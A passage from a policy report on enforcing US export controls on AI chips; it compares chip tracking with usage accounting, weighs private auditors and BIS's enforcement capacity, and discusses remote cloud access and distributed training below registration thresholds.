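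Missing chips can build up in a similar way. The 43 chips are 0.43 percent of the book stock. If an auditor waived any loss below 0.5 percent and the site closed its books every quarter, the site could lose about 200 chips a year without an investigation. The next year's accounts will also start from the physical count of 10,000, so the 43 missing chips would no longer appear in them. The operator should carry their serial numbers forward on a separate list until someone finds the chips or documents what happened to them.

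### From a question to a suspension

Most differences will turn out to be paperwork, so follow-up should start with the cheapest step and go further only if the answers are poor:

| Step | For the 43 chips | For the unexplained hours, if they pass the alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Ask the operator to explain each serial number | Ask for the gap by hall and by day |
| Records | Check courier receipts, repair orders and disposal certificates | Compare job logs with customers' invoices and electricity readings |
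| Remote check | Request timed answers from any chips said to be running, and view the rest on video | Compare power and network traffic in the affected halls with the job logs for a few weeks |
| Inspection | Count the racks and attest a sample of chips | Examine detailed logs on site and interview staff |
| Suspension | Stop new chip deliveries | Stop new chip deliveries and new grants of hours |

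Each step needs a deadline, or the operator could delay indefinitely. A supplier might allow five working days for the query and ten for the records, which would bring a serious case to a remote check within a month. The steps can also narrow the problem. If the repair orders account for 31 of the 43 chips, an inspector has only 12 to look for.

Inspectors should go to the site immediately if, for example, one of the missing serial numbers turns up in Shanghai or a server proves to be a replica, because a query would mainly warn whoever was responsible. They should also go immediately if the operator has given a false answer before.

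A refusal to cooperate should count against the operator, because otherwise an operator with something to hide would do better by refusing than by answering. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could presume a violation when an operator refuses, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation, or the rules could make refusal itself a violation. They also propose interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which need little new technology. An employee may know where the 12 chips went even if every document is in order, although interviews work less well when the people involved are loyal to one another.

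Suspending deliveries puts pressure on the partner but doesn't stop the chips it already has. A partner still waiting for three of its five batches has more to lose than one that has received them all. Suspending service to every user would do more immediate harm, possibly to a hospital or university that had no part in the problem. A supplier could therefore hold back new deliveries first and cut off existing service only for customers whose use it can't verify. Because a suspension can harm an honest partner, the supplier should tell the partner exactly what evidence would end it.

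BIS already has a similar sequence for its end-use checks, the visits in which US officials examine exported goods and the companies that receive them. Officials rate each check as favorable, unfavorable or unverified. Unverified means they couldn't complete the check, for example because they couldn't find the company or it refused them access. After an unfavorable or unverified check, BIS staff must put the company on an internal watch list, and if the check was unfavorable they must also open an investigative lead. If the check was unverified, they can nominate the company for the public Unverified List, which brings tighter restrictions.

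### BIS's record on follow-up

BIS has often failed to carry out these later steps. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Staff had opened no lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. Of 94 unverified checks, 23 led to a watch-list entry only after more than a year, and 15 had led to none. BIS blamed its heavy workload after the new sanctions on Russia. In a sample of 157 checks, 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the main case system.

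A second audit found similar problems with exports to China and Hong Kong. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports for checks in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Ninety-nine of those checks were still open in its system, and officials had never carried out 23 of them. Of the other 76, half had been open for more than a year. The system can't alert supervisors to overdue checks, and BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS agreed to improve its monitoring.

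Both audits cover all kinds of goods, so they don't show how well BIS follows up on AI chips specifically. But they suggest that more alarms would achieve little without more staff to investigate them. If 100 honest data centers submitted monthly accounts, with alarms set at twice the typical error, there would be about 27 false alarms a year. BIS could handle that number if a query resolved most of them, but not if each required an on-site check in a country such as Malaysia.

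The agency has few people for either task. In June 2025, each enforcement agent was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of the agency, said its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked for a large increase:

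| BIS enforcement unit | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Congress seems willing to provide much of the money, but it hasn't yet done so. The House bill would give BIS as a whole the $450 million that the administration requested, $215 million more than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate version would provide $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

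A stopgap law keeps agency funding largely at 2026 levels through December 11, unless Congress passes a final bill sooner (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). The White House budget office has prepared for another stopgap that would last until March 31 (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). BIS may therefore have to enforce its November rule for months with roughly last year's budget.

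### Who should check the accounts

The operator has to reconcile its own records, since it has the logs and the staff, but it can't be the final judge of a discrepancy it may have caused. The host country's government has legal authority over the site and could send inspectors more easily than the United States could, although it may want to protect a large local employer. BIS has the clearest interest in finding violations of US rules, but it doesn't have enough staff to examine every account.

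Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes using private auditors to get around the shortage. BIS would accredit the firms and approve their audit plans. Importers of certain goods would have to hire one, either as a license condition or in return for an exemption from the license requirement. The auditor would make random visits, use any cheaper methods it could develop, and report signs of diversion to BIS. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS, and new specialists could compete for the work.

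By the proposal's estimate, about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. That is about 840 inspections a year, with more visits to sites that have more chips. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks on all kinds of goods worldwide in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, so each million chips would require almost half as many visits as BIS now makes. One officer in the BIS program has covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

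Grunewald estimates that the audits would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price, and describes this as an upper bound. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a visit that includes travel, a rack count and live attestation. Even at ten times that price, the audits would cost only $25 a year per chip. BIS would need six to 14 full-time staff to run the program.

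The main weakness is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor. A firm that reports every discrepancy may lose clients to one that accepts explanations more readily, so competition could reward leniency as well as efficiency. BIS could penalize an auditor for failing to carry out its approved plan. This would catch a firm that skipped its visits, but proving that an inspector had visited and chosen not to look closely at a suspicious rack would be much harder.

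BIS could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors at random from the accredited list and setting their fees. Importers would still pay, but they couldn't choose a lenient firm or withhold payment after an unfavorable report. Auditors would have less reason to compete on price, so some of the expected savings might disappear. Rotating firms every few years would also help, because a new auditor has no reason to defend the previous one's conclusions.

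BIS would still need to check the auditors. Repeating 5 percent of their inspections without warning would take 42 visits a year for every million chips. An auditor that had approved a site where BIS then found replicas could lose its accreditation and therefore all of its audit clients, which would cost it far more than losing one importer.

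## When to rely on usage accounting and when to track items

Item tracking and usage accounting detect different problems, so the choice between them depends on what could go wrong and on who holds the chips. This table compares them in five cases:

| Case | What item tracking shows | What usage accounting shows | Earliest likely sign | What the supplier can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A consignment disappears before installation | No receipt, or a missed installation deadline | Nothing, since chips in storage also log no hours | Days, if someone checks receipts; months, if there is only a deadline | The chips, if someone finds them |
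| Someone removes chips from a running site | Unanswered location checks, or a gap at an inspection | Fewer available hours, unless the operator hides the drop | About a day, with daily location checks | The chips, if someone finds them |
| An operator rents capacity to a concealed customer | Every chip in place | Hours under another company's name | The identity check or the first bill; possibly never | Hours not yet used |
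| One agency spends another's allotment | Every chip in place | The wrong agency's jobs, if each agency has its own account | The next daily or monthly balance | An equal number of later hours |
| A partner hoards chips or hours | Chips still in storage | An unspent balance, or installed chips that sit idle | The first missed deadline or quarterly balance | Almost everything |

Item tracking is most clearly needed when a shipment goes missing. Suppose 100 servers containing 800 H100s leave a port and never reach the data center. Their usage account would show zero, just as it would if they were safe in a warehouse. At 40 percent utilization, the chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so a long delay in noticing the loss could allow a large amount of unrecorded computation.

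When chips leave a running site, the scheduler loses contact with them within minutes. But the people who took the chips may also control the scheduler, and could list the chips as idle. A location check is harder to fake, although a chip that has failed won't respond to it either.

Item tracking does not help detect a concealed customer. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal from December 2025 that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips total about 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold that BIS set in November 2026. Tencent's deal was not secret, but if Tencent had used a front company, an inspector in Japan would still have found all 15,000 chips where they were supposed to be.

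Misuse between agencies is usually the easiest kind to repair. If an interior ministry uses 120,000 of a health ministry's 300,000 chip-hours, the supplier can take those hours out of the interior ministry's next installment, and the health ministry gets its compute late. But if the two ministries share a login, their total usage will still match their total allocation, and nobody outside the ministries will notice.

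If a partner hoards compute, the supplier can recover nearly all of it because nobody has used it yet. The supplier can reclaim hours just by changing an account, but it needs a clause in the sales contract and the partner's cooperation to reclaim chips that the partner has bought.

### When the supplier keeps the machines

A partner that buys metered time from a data center in Virginia has no chip to divert, so the account should center on who the customer is, whom it works for and how much it can use. Heim and Egan (2023) made an early case for this in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, arguing that a cloud provider can restrict or end access at any stage, while a chip seller can't change how a buyer uses the chips after export. Location checks have narrowed that difference a little since 2023, but they can't switch a chip off.

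Heim and Egan suggested automatically warning customers when they reach 50 and 80 percent of a usage limit, and cutting off access for those that reach the limit without passing an identity check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use compute over time. The supplier therefore has to keep tracking usage for as long as the customer has an account.

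Ending access withholds only the compute that the customer hasn't used yet. At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP a day. A provider that discovers a concealed customer after 30 days has already supplied 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If it learns only from a twice-yearly report, it could have supplied 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The provider also has to be willing to act. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, so an operator that ends one early could lose years of revenue. Tan also warns that the US government can cut off Chinese customers as a group only once, and that doing so could speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. That warning is a reason for caution about cutting off a whole country, but a much weaker reason not to close one fraudulent account.

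The supplier still needs an inventory of its own chips. Without one, it can't calculate how many hours of compute were available or notice a theft by its staff. The inventory also matters when the chips get old, because selling used servers abroad makes the supplier a hardware exporter.

### When the partner holds the chips

A partner that holds the chips also controls the power, network and software around them, so it can switch off a usage meter or run work that bypasses the meter. A missing reading could mean the chips are idle, broken, gone or running unrecorded work.

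If usage reports stop arriving, tracking the chips makes the gap easier to interpret. Chips that responded to a location check the same morning are probably still on site, and the electricity supplier's readings can help to show whether they are running. If the chips don't respond to the location check either, someone has to inspect the site in person.

Some conditions don't require a usage meter. Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector can enforce a limit on how much computing power someone owns with only a declaration of the chips and a way to find undeclared ones. The approval that the United States gave Humain in 2025 resembles such a limit, since it covered up to 35,000 GB300 chips or the equivalent. Inspectors can check compliance with that number by counting chips, regardless of what Humain does with them. Chips in storage have no usage to meter, so they can only be counted.

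Counting items is not enough when the partner rents capacity to others, as the Indonesian company that served INF Tech did. A ministry that runs only its own work could manage with item tracking and simple usage logs. A cloud company that owns its chips also needs full customer records.

### Sites that a supplier operates abroad

An American company with a data center in Abu Dhabi can close a customer's account as easily as it could in Virginia. But local staff could remove chips, or the host government could take over the building. Closing every account would not stop someone with physical control of the servers from disconnecting them and using them for new work. The company therefore needs to track each chip as if it had sold the chip to a foreign buyer, and to keep the same customer records as a cloud provider at home.

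This mixed arrangement could soon cover many chips. According to EnterpriseAM, eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, have license-free status for their projects in the UAE.

If war damages a data center, the usage and item records for the same customer can end up covering different sites. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that a large cloud company can move work from a damaged data center to another site, typically abroad. The usage account then has to include the customer's computing at the new site, while the item records still cover the chips in the damaged building.

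### Finished work and small jobs

The main weakness of usage accounting is that nobody can take back finished work. A customer that has copied a trained model keeps it after losing its account. A smuggler who trains a model on illegally obtained chips keeps it too, so this is not a general argument for item tracking. But the smuggler can start training a second model at once, while the former customer has to find another provider first. Because cutting off access comes too late to stop the first model, the provider should check identities before it grants access.

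Some harmful uses may also need too little compute to stand out in any usage account. Avellar and Grunewald add that people pursuing such uses could get enough compute at home or from smuggled chips, and therefore regard checks on use as only one layer of enforcement. Item tracking doesn't fill this gap, because a server can be used for harm without leaving its approved location. BIS addresses part of the problem by considering purpose. It has determined that Americans who provide services for training AI models may need a license if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for organizations based in arms-embargoed countries.

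Small rentals can matter in total even if each is harmless. Heim and Egan warned that companies could rent compute abroad for many minor tasks to free their domestic chips for training. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* estimates that even the minimum reported amount of remote access could increase the compute available to China by at least 60 percent in 2026. To detect heavy use of small rentals, Heim and Egan proposed that providers report total sales by region every six months, including sales below any threshold.

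### Training spread across many sites

DiLoCo methods reduce the constant data exchange that normally keeps a training run in one place. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of their changes and average them. An ordinary internet connection can carry this traffic.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who uses these methods to get around a proposed treaty. The treaty would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to register. The developer keeps each site at or below that size, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second and trains for up to two years. These are the cheapest networks that the simulator found for four targets:

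| Training compute, in FLOP | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Compute adjusted for model quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 34 | 544 GH200s | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first column already accounts for the inefficiency of training across separate sites. The 34-site network wastes about 63 percent of its computing, mostly because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. The last column also accounts for the limited size of the model a small site can hold, because a small model gains less and less from extra training. With both losses counted, the $3.8 billion network does no better than a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site.

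These results are simulated, and the larger ones are long extrapolations. The largest real DiLoCo run that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of 10²⁵ FLOP. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters.

The two-year limit also assumes that the treaty has slowed AI progress. At the current pace, a project that started later would overtake the run after about four and a half months, according to Rahman's formula. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in that time would take more than five times as many chips. But some of the assumptions were too pessimistic about the technology. Covenant-72B compressed its data about nine times as much as the simulator's original setting, with almost no loss of quality. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

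Rahman's study provides stronger evidence for tracking chips than against usage accounting. The developer in the study owns the hardware and hides the sites, so an inspector would have no customer accounts to examine. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. In the 10²⁵ case, distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one place, so the developer has to make more purchases that an investigator could trace. If many chips stopped responding to location checks, that would also attract attention, though the registry would still miss older, unregistered chips.

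Rahman also recommends recording memory, which TPP doesn't measure. Fifty A100s have about the same computing power as 16 H100s but more than three times the memory, so they can train a larger model at each site. A memory limit would raise the cost of a hidden 10²⁵ run by roughly half. Whistleblower rewards could help too, because hundreds of sites need many installers and technicians, any of whom could report the project. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would reward reports of chip export violations.

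BIS's threshold is far looser than the limit in the study. The 544 chips in the 34-site network total about 8.6 million TPP, so a restricted company could rent them all in one large data center and stay under the 12 million threshold. Without the losses from distribution, the chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine months.

A customer that wanted more compute could divide its training among several operators, who could notice only by combining their records. It is unclear whether BIS would treat their sites as linked. A training run that repeatedly averages copies of one model might fit the rule's description of linked data centers, but the wording seems meant for how operators connect their own facilities.

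An individual renter can come much closer to the compute needed to train a leading model than Tan suggests. Tan describes INF Tech's 2,300 rented Blackwell chips as enough to adjust leading models, but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. At the B200's speed and 40 percent utilization, those chips could perform about 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, close to the Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5 that Rahman cites. Some gap remains, because newer models have probably used more and few developers would wait a year.

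### Cost and intrusiveness

Cloud providers already record chip-hours and chip types for billing, so a basic usage account costs them little. Identity checks cost more. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that such checks cost financial firms in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022, but they expect a much smaller burden on cloud companies because few customers rent large amounts of compute. Their expectation seems reasonable for customers near BIS's threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer with 758 H100s pays about $13 million a year, so even a $100,000 investigation would cost less than 1 percent of that. Checking hundreds of small customers in case they share a parent company would be harder to justify.

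Item tracking is cheap compared with the hardware. The earlier estimates for location checks and private audits total $5 to $15 per chip each year, while Rahman puts the price of an H100 at $25,000. Even if the audits cost ten times the estimate, the total would be under $40 per chip a year.

For many partners, the type of access will matter more than the price. A defense ministry might accept a count of its chips but refuse to disclose anything about its work. A commercial cloud company might object less to a site visit than to handing over its customer list.

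### What partners give up under remote supply

Remote supply spares a partner the cost of buildings, power and repairs, and keeps foreign inspectors out of the country, but the supplier or its government can end the service. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) argues that inequality in AI now depends on who has the capacity to produce it, as well as who has access to it. A country that rents all its compute has access but lacks that capacity.

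Partners that own chips have more control but still depend on the United States. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that Washington can revoke Saudi Arabia's license for a specific product or user, whereas the UAE has a standing status in the regulations. Losing a license mainly threatens future deliveries, since chips already in the country can keep running, but losing a cloud account could stop a public service the same day.

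Renting also exposes a partner to surveillance. Tan notes that cloud providers can technically monitor customers' work, though they generally say they don't. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect intelligence from American providers about foreigners outside the United States. Tan presents this as a possible benefit of letting Chinese companies rent American compute, but it is a drawback for a friendly government deciding where to run its tax system.

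Tan expects host governments to resist US controls on data centers in their countries, and warns that the cost of customer checks could push some operators toward Chinese chips. A shortage of Chinese chips for export limits that option for now.

A partner can reduce its exposure by owning enough chips for essential services and renting the rest. Its contract could require notice and a stated reason before any suspension, except in an emergency. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions, which would keep one government from shutting down a partner's computing on its own. However, a slow approval would give a real violator more time.

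Another option is a "digital embassy", a data center abroad that operates under the partner's own laws. Since 2019, Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg facility that local officials can't enter without Estonia's approval, according to EnterpriseAM. No Gulf state has a digital embassy yet. If a partner ran AI chips in one, the host country could count the chips on arrival and measure their electricity use, but it would have to rely on the partner's word about who used them.

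### Minimum records for each form of delivery

These suggested minimums go beyond current US requirements in several places. Chips in storage have their own row because nobody can meter them:

| Form of delivery | Item records | Identity and usage records | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the partner owns, in storage | Serial number, public key, model, license, holder and place of each chip; receipts; installation deadline | Intended operator and users | Count on arrival; follow-up at the deadline |
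| Chips the partner owns, installed | The same, plus rack position, first attestation, repairs and disposals | Each customer's ultimate parent and beneficiaries; most chips it could use at once; active chip-hours | Frequent location checks; monthly reconciliation; random inspections |
| Chips a supplier operates abroad | The same as for installed chips, with the supplier responsible | The same, plus any movement of work between sites and any suspension of access | The same, with an outside auditor for both sets of records |
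| Computing time from the supplier's own country | The supplier's own inventory; none from the partner | Each customer's ultimate parent and beneficiaries; most chips it could use at once; chip-hours used; prepaid balance; any suspension of access | Identity check before access; automatic usage warnings; monthly reconciliation |
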